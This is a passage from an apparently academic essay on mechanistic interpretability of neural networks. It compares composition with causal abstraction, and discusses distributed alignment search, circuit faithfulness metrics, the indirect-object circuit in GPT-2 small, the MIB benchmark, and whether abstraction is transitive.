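and the answer is "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is positive. On (1,1), the hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28, which gives 0.08, and the other three inputs give negative results. An obvious guess is that H1 stands for the first input and H2 for the second. To test it, run the network on (0,1) and give H1 the value it has on (1,1). The hidden units are then 0.60 and 0.94, and the result is −0.26, "false". The algorithm, with its first variable changed to true and its second already true, answers "true". The guess fails.

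The weights in this network rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden activations back, we get two new coordinates, R1 and R2, which equal X1 and X2. We can repeat the experiment on these coordinates by replacing R1 with 1, leaving R2 at 1, and rotating the result into hidden activations. The units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

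Replacing H1 and H2 with R1 and R2 is a translation, a reversible re-description of a model in new variables. *Causal Abstraction* proves that every translation is an exact transformation. A translation keeps the level of abstraction the same but changes which interventions look simple. Fixing R1 while keeping R2 as it was requires changing both H1 and H2 by amounts that depend on the current input. Interventions that only fix units at constants can't do this, so Geiger and his co-authors had to extend the theory to interventions that edit a unit's structural function instead of replacing it with a fixed value.

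An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a low-level model if it is a constructive abstraction of that model after a translation from some permitted class, such as rotations of a layer's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. The choice of class matters because, with no restriction, nearly any algorithm would qualify.

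### A trained network for the same task

The hand-built network shows that a neural network can implement the three-gate algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues asked whether training also produces networks that implement it. They trained networks with three hidden layers of ReLU units on the same task, but represented each symbol by a random list of numbers and tested the networks on symbols that were not in the training data. The networks solved the task perfectly.

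They used distributed alignment search to find the variables. The researchers freeze the network and the algorithm and choose how many directions of a layer to assign to each high-level variable. They start with a rotation of that layer, perform interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, then adjusts the rotation step by step to make the outputs agree as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning a different set of coordinates.

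For comparison, the researchers searched for groups of ordinary units that matched B1 and B2, and also tried the unit grouping closest to their learned rotation. The table gives the IIA in the first hidden layer. The network answers "true" or "false", so guessing would score about 0.5.

| How B1 and B2 correspond to the layer | IIA |
|---|---|
| Best groups of units found by search | 0.60 |
| Groups of units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
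| Rotation of a 16-unit layer, 1 direction for each variable | 0.88 |
| Rotation of a 16-unit layer, 2 directions for each variable | 0.97 |
| Rotation of a 16-unit layer, 8 directions for each variable | 1.00 |

The researchers found no good match between the algorithm and groups of units, but they found a perfect match after a rotation. The evidence for the first finding is weaker than the evidence for the second. The search covered only groups of neighbouring units in a sliding window and missed a better grouping that scored 0.73, so it may have missed others. The rotation scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation. The perfect score uses all sixteen directions of the layer, eight for each comparison, but two for each already gave 0.97.

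Other results make it more plausible that the network compares the symbols within each pair. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first symbol and leaves all the computation to the last step also solves the task, but its IIA stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 in the first layer. The researchers then tried to split the directions for "the first pair matches" into smaller parts that encoded the first symbol, and IIA was again about 0.5. The directions therefore seem to encode the relation between the symbols rather than the symbols themselves. An algorithm with only the first comparison as an intermediate variable reached 0.99 in a 32-unit layer, but it is hardly a competitor because it is the three-gate algorithm without B2.

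The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Distributed alignment search found directions in the ninth layer that matched a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But the researchers could split these directions into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. BERT therefore appears to store the two words separately in this layer, and later layers can work out the relation from them. So a perfect IIA for a variable does not show that the network has already computed that variable.

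A search over rotations might also find a match in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which answered the equality task at chance. The method could not raise the IIA above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen numbers in the input, because it had many more random directions to choose from. The trained networks had 16 or 32 units in each layer, no more than their inputs, so this effect is unlikely to explain their scores. A high IIA would be weaker evidence in a much wider network.

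## How do composition and abstraction come apart?

In the example network, units H1 and H2 are components of the activity of comparing the first pair of symbols. They also form the group of variables that corresponds to B1 in the three-gate algorithm. B1 is therefore one level above them in two senses, by composition and by abstraction. These senses are distinct, because elsewhere in the same network only one of them applies.

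### The two relations side by side

| | Composition | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What it relates | The activity of a whole and the activity of a working part | Two causal models of one system |
| What the upper item covers | More than the lower item, which is only a portion of it | The same system, in less detail |
| What has to hold | The part contributes to what the whole does | The map between the models carries over the effects of interventions |
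| How to test it | Mutual manipulability or its revised version: change the part and watch the whole's activity | A commuting diagram: intervene then map, map then intervene, and compare |
| "Same level" | Both are components of one mechanism, and neither is a component of the other | A reversible translation turns one model into the other |

The two meanings of "same level" permit different inferences. If one translation turns model M into model N and another turns N into P, the two together turn M into P, so all three models can share a level of abstraction. Levels of mechanism do not work this way, as Craver acknowledges in reply to a problem that the philosopher Lindley Darden raised. In the example network, comparing the first pair and comparing the second pair are both components of reaching the final answer, and neither is a component of the other, so they are at the same level. H1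 is a component of comparing the first pair only, so it is also at the same level as comparing the second pair. But H1 is at a lower level than comparing the first pair.

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, warn that if any coarser description counts as a new level, dropping a few decimal places is enough to create one. Causal abstraction is stricter because the coarser description must still get the effects of interventions right, a requirement that total cholesterol fails. But a description can still meet this requirement and lose an important distinction. If we round the example network's output to one decimal place, 0 and 0.01 both become 0.0, so the description no longer distinguishes "yes" from "no". It still satisfies the formal condition for every interchange intervention, because no other variable depends on the output. The analyst therefore has to decide which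 distinctions are worth keeping before the condition can be useful.

### Four combinations in one network

H4 is a part of the network but not an abstraction of it. It is a component of comparing the two pairs, but its value does not determine the answer. H4 is 1 on both (1,0,0,1), where the answer is "yes", and (0,0,0,1), where the answer is "no". A causal model with only X3, X4 and H4 would also satisfy the formal condition, because no other variable affects these three. But this model leaves out the network's answer, so it describes only how H4 gets its value, not how the network solves the task.

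Conversely, the three-gate algorithm abstracts the network but is not part of it. Craver makes the same point about Marr's scheme, where the algorithm has no location within the computation, is not a stage of it, and does not work alongside other parts to bring it about. An experimenter can silence H4 and leave the other units running, but can silence the three-gate algorithm only by intervening on the units themselves.

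Grouping H1 and H2 into one variable involves both composition and abstraction, in two steps that are easy to mistake for one. The first step combines the two units into a whole. This loses no detail, so the description is no more abstract than before. The second step merges the values (1,0) and (0,1), which makes the description more abstract, but the variable still describes the same two units.

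H1 and H3 are not related by composition or abstraction, because neither unit is a component of anything the other does and neither summarises the other. When the input changes from (1,0,0,0) to (1,0,1,0), H1 stays at 1 while H3 goes from 0 to 1. They are at the same level only in other senses, such as depth.

### Why a group of variables looks like a whole

Constructive abstraction requires the analyst to sort low-level variables into groups, but the members of a group need not be components, and components need not belong to a group. Abstraction is easy to confuse with composition because a circle drawn around H1 and H2 and labeled B1 looks much like a drawing of a whole and its parts.

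Suppose we add to the first hidden layer a unit D that receives X1 and sends output to no other unit. We can put D in the group for B1 and ignore its value when we work out B1. Every intervention on the group still has the right effect, so the three-gate algorithm is still a constructive abstraction of the enlarged network. But D is not a component of comparing the first pair, because setting it to another value does not change K3. Conversely, a K unit such as K1 can be a component of reaching the final answer even though it belongs to the leftover group and corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

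The resemblance breaks down further when the variables lie along directions. In the small network whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees, the coordinates that match the inputs are

- R1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2
- R2 = 0.94·H2 − 0.34·H1

After the translation, each coordinate forms its own group, but the units do not divide into groups, because R1 and R2 are each made up of both units. Two different variables would then have exactly the same parts. The same happens on a larger scale in the trained equality network, where each of the eight directions for "the first pair matches" can draw on all sixteen units of the layer.

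Craver's account can partly accommodate cases like this. He points out that components often lack the clear boundaries of ordinary objects. A synapse consists of part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them, and these pieces count as one thing because of what they do together. A mechanist could likewise count R1 as a component because it carries the first input towards the output. But Craver also says that parts, in his sense, take up some of the space the whole occupies. A synapse has its own location, whereas R1 and R2 depend on the same two units at the same time, so location doesn't distinguish them. A mechanist who accepts them as components has to give up this spatial idea of a part.

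Geiger and colleagues, in their account of implementation, draw a similar lesson from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. They say that something like a set of points in activation space may carry a meaning inside a trained network, and that a neuron or set of neurons generally does not.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a causal model in which a variable of the algorithm has even less to correspond to. The model has the usual four inputs and two intermediate variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 takes in all four inputs and records whether the two pairs show the same relation, and the output copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out, because it matches exactly when D1 equals D2. A reversible re-description therefore turns this model into the three-gate algorithm. To hold B1 at 1, however, an experimenter would have to hold D1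 at 1 and also replace D2's structural function with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs. They conclude that a value of B1 corresponds to an operation on this model, not to any set of its states.

### Moving in one sense only

A description can become more abstract while its subject stays at the same compositional level. Suppose an attention head in a language model always gives almost all its attention weight to the token before the current one. A full description of the head lists its parameters and the relevance scores they produce. A coarser description is that the head copies information from the previous token. If the coarser description correctly predicts what happens when researchers patch the head's inputs, it is an abstraction of the full one. Both describe the whole head, so they are at the same compositional level.

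Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, discuss the standard simplified formula for a neuron's firing rate, which has the same form as the rule for a unit in an artificial network. They call it a provisional abstraction that is reasonably accurate for neurons in the visual system but certainly not complete. It leaves out the ion channels, which Craver's account places at a lower level of mechanism than the cell. Someone who moves from studying one ion channel to using this formula goes up in both mechanism and abstraction, from a part to the cell and from detail to summary. Someone who replaces a detailed simulation of the whole cell with the formula goes up only in abstraction.

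Cao and Yamins mention that neuroscientists average recorded spikes over time windows, repeated trials or several cells. All three kinds of averaging discard detail, but averaging one cell's spikes over time gives a coarser description of that cell, whereas averaging across cells describes the group they belong to.

Abstraction can even remove nearly everything about the parts except how they connect. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that scientists can explain what a mechanism does from its pattern of causal connections, using tools such as graph theory and ignoring the specifics of the parts. They illustrate this with research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In the example network, H1, H2 and K3 fit the same description as H3, H4 and K4. Two units receive the same two inputs with opposite weights,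 and a later unit adds their activations. This description is more abstract than the table of weights, but it is still about individual units and how they work together.

We can also go down a compositional level without becoming more concrete. The three-gate algorithm describes the whole task as deciding whether two pairs show the same relation. One working part of that task is comparing the first pair, which the algorithm describes with the variable B1. Moving from the whole task to this part takes us down a level, but we still speak only of "same" and "different" and learn nothing about weights, ReLU or the number of units. We can go down again to H1 and say only that it signals the pair (1,0), which is far less detailed than a full list of the network's weights.

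Craver allows in a footnote that an explanation may have to cite more abstract properties of the parts when different lower-level details would produce the same behaviour in the whole. Interpretability researchers who call a description "low-level" therefore need to say whether they mean that it concerns small parts or that it is detailed.

### Are abstract descriptions levels of mechanism?

Some mechanists think abstraction and mechanism are more closely related than this comparison suggests. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out detail. To explain a general phenomenon, it has to pick out the components, causal powers and organisation that produce the phenomenon across cases. On their view, an abstract account of how parts make up a phenomenon is a mechanistic explanation in its own right, not an incomplete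 sketch of one.

Cao and Yamins similarly conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good abstract models of the mechanism in the ventral visual pathway, a series of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. They start from a criterion by David Kaplan and Craver, which counts a model as explanatory when its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations. Cao and Yamins also require that a model be detailed enough to run and reproduce the phenomenon, and that researchers map it to a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain to another's.

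In the example network, the three-gate algorithm does well by Kaplan and Craver's criterion. B1 and B2 correspond to identifiable groups of units, and C's dependence on them corresponds to a causal route from those units to the output. The algorithm therefore describes a mechanism, though in little detail.

Mechanists can also point to what Craver calls micro-realisation, the relation between a property of a whole and its complete, organised collection of parts. This relation combines decomposition with added detail. When researchers replace "the network tests whether the two relations match" with an account of all the network's units and connections, they both break the network into parts and describe it more concretely.

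This does not make the algorithm a higher level of mechanism than the units. Micro-realisation involves all the units together, whereas levels of mechanism rank a whole's activity above the activity of each component. The formula for a neuron's firing rate is more abstract than a detailed simulation of the neuron, but if that alone put it at a higher level of mechanism, the neuron would be at a higher level than itself. Craver rejects any notion of levels with that result, and so requires a component to be a part other than the whole. Mechanists can still claim that abstract computational descriptions are mechanistic, but they have to concede that abstraction alone does not put a description at a higher level of mechanism.

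Ranking descriptions can still be a way to learn about the things described. In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook distinguish what an account of levels ranks from what people use it for. They read Marr as ranking descriptions in order to organise research. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also ranked descriptions, but he used them to make claims about how cognition itself is organised. A claim that a network implements the three-gate algorithm resembles Pylyshyn's use, because it uses a description, the algorithm, to make a claim about how the network is organised.

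Geiger and colleagues define implementation as abstraction under translation, without mentioning working parts. They think this is enough for manipulation and control, because we can use the algorithm to work out which operations on the network will have which effects. However, their definition relates two causal models, so it applies to a brain or any other physical system only after someone has represented that system as a causal model. Choosing the model's variables involves deciding how to divide up the system, and the definition doesn't cover that decision.

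They also accept that implementation in this sense does not guarantee a good explanation. In their example, a child has learned to judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and then sees pairs of arrows. If the child really uses the three-gate algorithm, we would expect success on the arrows too. But this prediction is safe only if a pair of arrows produces the right internal state, which depends on whether the algorithm's variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". Under their definition, if the class of translations is permissive enough, the example network and the model with D1 and D2 both implement the three-gate algorithm. Yet Geiger and colleagues accept that we might not want to explain a child's success by the algorithm if the child worked like the model with D1 and D2. The two models differ in their working parts, since the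 example network has a separate group of units for each comparison and the other model has nothing that compares the second pair by itself.

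## Is a circuit a piece of the network or an algorithm the network runs?

Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" in two senses. A circuit can be a subgraph, made up of the nodes and edges in the network's computational graph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. It can also be a causal model that researchers believe the network implements, such as the three-gate algorithm. The subgraph is a piece of the network and the algorithm is a simplified description of it, so someone who uses one word for both can slip from composition to abstraction without noticing.

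### Where and what

Chris Olah and his colleagues popularised the term "circuit" in 2020 with a research programme called "Circuits". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the programme framed neural networks as interpretable features "connected by understandable algorithms". This description includes both meanings of the term, since the features and connections are parts of the network and the algorithms are what those parts carry out.

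Later work mostly defines a circuit as a subgraph. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) do so in *Interpretability in the Wild*, noting that their version is coarser than Olah's because its nodes are whole components, such as attention heads, instead of features. But Geiger and colleagues call the three-gate algorithm a "binary circuit" in their account of implementation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses "circuit" for a subgraph and "Boolean circuit" for the logic gates that might explain the subgraph.

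That paper also separates the two ideas by defining an explanation of a network's behaviour as a pair. The "where" is a subgraph with at least one path from an input to an output. The "what" is a map that assigns a group of neurons to each variable of an algorithm and converts their activations into that variable's values. The map is consistent if it satisfies a commuting condition like the one for exact transformations, checked one variable at a time.

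Researchers can look for either the subgraph or the algorithm first. In the "where-then-what" order, they find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. They judge the subgraph by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. In the "what-then-where" order, they propose an algorithm and then search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, as distributed alignment search does. They judge the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A low circuit error is evidence only about the subgraph, because calculating it doesn't involve an algorithm or a map between an algorithm and the network. Passing either test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

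### Scoring a subgraph

To test a subgraph, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing each component's normal activation, commonly with zero, the component's average activation over some set of inputs, or its activation on a different input. If the behaviour persists, the subgraph is sufficient for it.

The choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose we propose a subgraph of the example network that leaves out K3 and K4, the two units that only shrink the "no" output. The table compares the three replacements over all sixteen inputs.

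| Replacement for K3 and K4 | Output when the answer is "yes" | Output when the answer is "no" | Agreement with the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | 0 | 0.01 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Average (0.5 each) | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Values from another input | 0 | 1, 0.01 or 0 | 87.5% |

The errors in the last row occur when both pairs differ in the other input. K3 and K4 are then both 1, which subtracts 1.98 from the output sum and turns a "no" into a "yes". This happens in 32 of the 256 possible pairings of inputs, so the same subgraph has a circuit error of 0 or 12.5%, depending on the replacement.

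*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports the same sensitivity in transformers and argues that there is often no correct ablation method. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the subgraph must include the parts that compute it. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the subgraph only has to choose between names. The paper concludes that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

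### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied this kind of task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

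They proposed a simple algorithm for the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They also proposed a subgraph of 26 heads, which they found by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal one head sends to particular later components with the signal it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered. Three groups of heads correspond roughly to the steps of the algorithm. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass this information to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads copy the name they attend to into the output. Two other groups help to detect the repetition. The Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely, and the Backup Name Movers take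 over when researchers knock out the regular Name Movers.

Wang and colleagues judged the subgraph by three criteria:

- A subgraph is faithful if it performs like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, which is 87% of its performance.
- It is complete if it also behaves like the model after researchers remove the same parts from both. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit, either of which is enough. A subgraph with one copy is faithful but incomplete, because if we remove that copy from both, the subgraph fails and the network carries on.
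- It is minimal if every node matters, at least once some of the other nodes are gone.

Every head passed the third test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole group at a time, affected the subgraph and the model similarly. But when the researchers searched for the sets whose removal made the two differ most, they found one that left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

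Faithfulness alone can also favour a worse subgraph. A simpler subgraph with 13 of the 26 heads came within 0.1 of the full model, but it was easier to prove incomplete because it had no Backup Name Movers.

### What the benchmarks found

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a benchmark for interpretability methods with a separate track for each half of an explanation. One track scores methods for finding subgraphs, and the other scores methods for finding an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. For the first track, they define the faithfulness of a subgraph C of a network N as

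f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the subgraph recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means it matches the full network.

The score can exceed 1. In the example network, if m is the gap between the "no" and "yes" outputs, setting K3 and K4 to zero gives a gap of 1, compared with 0.01 in the full network, so f is 100. Leaving out K3 and K4 is an improvement if we want the parts that help the network separate the two answers, but a score of 100 is a serious mismatch if we want to know how the network works. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier studies mixed up these two aims. They therefore use one measure that increases with faithfulness and another, the circuit-model distance, that measures how far faithfulness is from 1.

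They calculate both over ten subgraph sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, so that a method can't get the best score by doing well at just one size. A distance of 0 is best, and randomly chosen subgraphs scored about 0.7. On the indirect-object task, the best method overall scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in four language models, but it scored only 0.22 on a set of harder science questions. These averages give little weight to small subgraphs, because sizes up to 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range. A very low distance therefore shows that a method works at most sizes, but a tiny subgraph may still not be enough.

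Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known subgraph, so that they could check which edges each method found. The best method scored 0.81 out of a possible 1, and random guessing scored 0.44. Exact patching, which measures each edge's effect directly, scored only 0.28. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. For example, a network with two copies of a circuit would fail only if both were removed.

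*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on this benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable both worked well for finding subgraphs. Basing an explanation on whether a subgraph includes one particular edge is therefore risky.

### What a subgraph test claims

Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that a successful subgraph test amounts to a very weak abstraction claim. The high-level model has only three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that is 1 when the connections outside the subgraph are ablated and 0 otherwise. Y is the full network's output when Z is 0 and the behaviour that the subgraph should preserve when Z is 1. This model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the subgraph preserves that behaviour.

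None of the three variables describes what happens inside the subgraph. In the model with the intermediate variables D1 and D2, nothing depends on D1, so we can ablate it without changing the answer. We can also ablate K3 and K4 in the example network without changing the answer, at least if we replace them with zeros. Both tests give a high-level model with an input, a switch and an answer, in which the switch doesn't affect the answer. But only the example network compares the second pair by itself.

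Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing an algorithm. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that give the algorithm's variables the same values, and check whether the network still performs well. For the three-gate algorithm, they could replace the activations of H1 and H2 on (1,0) with those on (0,1), because both inputs count as "different". This checks whether the network ignores a distinction the algorithm ignores. But causal scrubbing never switches B1 from "different" to "same" to see whether the answer changes as predicted. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing performs no interventions on the algorithm, so they represent the method with the same kind of three-variable model.

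### Containment mistaken for abstraction

A smaller subgraph and a higher-level description both leave things out, but ablating a unit is different from dropping a variable in an abstraction. If we drop K3 and K4 from the description of the example network, we connect their causes directly to the output, which remains 0 or 0.01. If we instead ablate them by setting them to zero, their influence disappears and the "no" output becomes 1. The ablated network is the original network under an intervention, and we still describe its remaining units by the same weights. Unlike the three-gate algorithm, this description merges no values, so it is no more abstract than the original.

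In a series of nested subgraphs, the smallest omits most of the others' parts rather than summarising them, so the series is not a hierarchy of explanations, although it can look like one. For example, a method that ranks edges by importance can produce a subgraph with 1% of them, then one with 10% that contains the first, and so on up to the whole network. In GPT-2 small, going from 13 heads to 26 mostly adds Backup and Negative Name Movers, which work alongside the original heads. This does not explain how a Name Mover copies a name. To go down a level of mechanism, we would have to look inside the head, at the weights that determine where it attends and those that determine what it writes.

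Overlap between subgraphs is weak evidence that they compute the same thing. The indirect-object subgraph includes induction heads, which researchers first described as continuing repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head predicts B. Wang and colleagues found that in the indirect-object task these heads instead help to signal where the repeated name first appeared, though they did not work out how. A subgraph for continuing patterns and one for indirect objects can evidently share a head that does a different job in each. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* adds that overlap with a supposedly correct subgraph can mislead if researchers found that subgraph with a different kind of ablation.

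A high faithfulness score is also not evidence that a model runs a particular algorithm. In the benchmark's tests of two-digit addition and subtraction, the best subgraphs of Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, reproduced the model's behavior almost perfectly, with a circuit-model distance of 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random subgraphs. Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the model adds by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1. If researchers replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, a model that uses this algorithm should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search, the best method on average, reached an IIA of only 54% across layers and 65% in the best layer. The researchers say that the model may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that their methods could not detect.

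### What to add to a subgraph

To support an abstraction claim, researchers need to name the algorithm's variables, map parts of the network or directions in its activations to them, and show that interchange interventions have the predicted effects. They also need to include interventions for which rival algorithms would produce different results.

The benchmark does this for multiple-choice questions. The proposed algorithm works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in one question and second in another, which labels its choices with different letters. Researchers run the model on the first question and insert activations from the second. If these encode the position, the model should output the letter in second place in the first question. If they encode the answer's letter, it should output the letter from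 the second question. For the position variable, distributed alignment search averaged an IIA of 77% across layers in Llama-3.1 and reached 91% in the best layer. This is much better evidence for the algorithm than a faithful subgraph would be, though the researchers had only about 100 examples.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark does something similar for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. The benchmark uses a causal model with a variable for each signal to predict the logit difference after an intervention. Matching the variables to directions within the heads' outputs gave mean squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. These errors were lower than those from matching the variables to whole heads, but the predictions were still typically off by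 about 1.5, which is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' study.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence by testing the indirect-object algorithm on inputs where it should fail. If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated the other name instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This suggests that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But it still preferred the right name in most of the altered sentences, so the three steps cannot be its whole method.

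Researchers must also test the algorithm in the full network, because a subgraph test cuts off the rest of the network while an abstraction test leaves it running. Under an algorithm based on the 13-head subgraph, GPT-2 small should fail without its Name Movers. But removing them reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over.

### Comparing algorithms without comparing subgraphs

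Two networks can run the same algorithm using different parts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect such cases without first stating the algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To compare two models, they make variants of each by changing components outside its subgraph for the task, assuming this leaves the algorithm unchanged. They then measure the similarity of two networks by how closely a linear transformation can turn one's internal activations into the other's. If a model is much more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two models probably use different algorithms. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants and 1 if it is closer to the other model just as often.

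Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the right result. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

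They then returned to indirect objects, comparing GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same subgraph, while Pythia models of every size share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Larger Pythia models use more components for the task, so the method seems to measure something other than the number of components. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

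The method still requires a subgraph for each model, so that researchers know which components they can safely change. If the subgraph is incomplete, a change outside it may alter the algorithm, as removing Backup Name Movers might in GPT-2 small. High congruity also does not reveal what the shared algorithm is. Researchers who have already explained a small model could use high congruity as evidence that the explanation carries over to a larger one, but they would still need interchange interventions to justify the first explanation.

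## If one description abstracts a second and the second a third, does the first abstract the third?

Researchers often simplify a network in stages. They might match a trained layer with an algorithm, shorten the algorithm, and then conclude that the network runs the short version. This conclusion follows only if abstraction is transitive, meaning that whenever H abstracts M and M abstracts L, H also abstracts L. Exact transformations are transitive on one condition, but interpretability researchers usually test a narrower relation, abstraction under translation, which is not always transitive.

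### Joining two diagrams

Let the step from L to M use the state map τ1 and the intervention map ω1, and let the step from M to H use τ2 and ω2. Let i be any intervention on L that both steps cover.

1. The first step is exact, so τ1(state of L under i) = state of M under ω1(i).
2. The second step is exact, so τ2(state of M under ω1(i)) = state of H under ω2(ω1(i)).
3. If we apply τ2 to both sides of line 1 and then use line 2, we get τ2(τ1(state of L under i)) = state of H under ω2(ω1(i)).

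Line 3 is the condition for an exact transformation from L to H. In diagram form, two commuting squares that share a side make a commuting rectangle. The other requirements also hold for the composition. If ω1 reaches every intervention on M and ω2 reaches every intervention on H, then their composition reaches every intervention on H. If both maps preserve the ordering of interventions, so does their composition.

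Rubenstein and colleagues prove as a lemma that it does. They use the lemma to show that we can drop a set of variables from a model by dropping one at a time. Geiger and colleagues state the same result in *Causal Abstraction*, provided that the combined maps are defined. They need this condition because their maps can leave out some states and interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues make the permitted interventions part of the model, so when two steps share a middle model, the permitted interventions on it are the same in both.

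In practice, two researchers can easily use the same equations with different interventions. Take the model with the intermediate variables D1 and D2, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches and the answer depends only on D2. Suppose one researcher compares this model with the three-gate algorithm by changing only the inputs, and finds that they agree on all sixteen. A second researcher shortens the three-gate algorithm by dropping B2, and finds that the two versions match exactly when B1 is held at 0 or 1. Holding D1 at 1 on the input (1,0,0,1) leaves the answer at "yes", because nothing depends on D1, but someone who combined the two results would wrongly predict "no". The first researcher never covered an intervention that corresponds to holding B1, so the two results together support only claims about changes to the inputs.

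Two theorems from Rubenstein and colleagues can be combined in this way. The first shows that a model of the values at which a linear system settles is an exact transformation of the system's evolution over time. The second shows that a model of the average of the causes and the average of the effects is an exact transformation of a linear model with many causes and many effects, provided every cause has the same total influence on the effects. The second theorem needs interventions that fix all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both, and the first allows these because it covers holding any set of variables constant for all time. For a system that satisfies both theorems, the model of the averages is therefore an exact transformation of the whole process over time. Neither theorem covers a brief intervention on one variable.

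### From the network to a bare table

The example network, the three-gate algorithm and a table that lists only the correct answer for each input also form a chain. To get from the algorithm to the table, we drop B1 and B2. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping an intermediate variable is exact as long as no permitted intervention acts on it, so we first have to give up interventions on B1 and B2.

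| Description | Variables | Interventions the chain still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Example network | 13 | Any unit |
| Three-gate algorithm | 7 | The inputs, the group H1 and H2, the group H3 and H4, and the output |
| Input-output table | 5 | The inputs and the output |

On the input (1,0,0,1), the network ends in a state that the first map turns into B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. The second map keeps only the inputs and C = 1, which is the entry in the table. If we hold H1 and H2 at 0 on the same input, the network answers "no". The algorithm predicts this through B1, but the table cannot represent the intervention. The table is still an abstraction of the network, but it predicts the results of fewer experiments than the algorithm does. Transitivity guarantees that the last description in a chain is correct about the interventions it covers, but in a long chain it may cover very few.

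### Where linear translations break the chain

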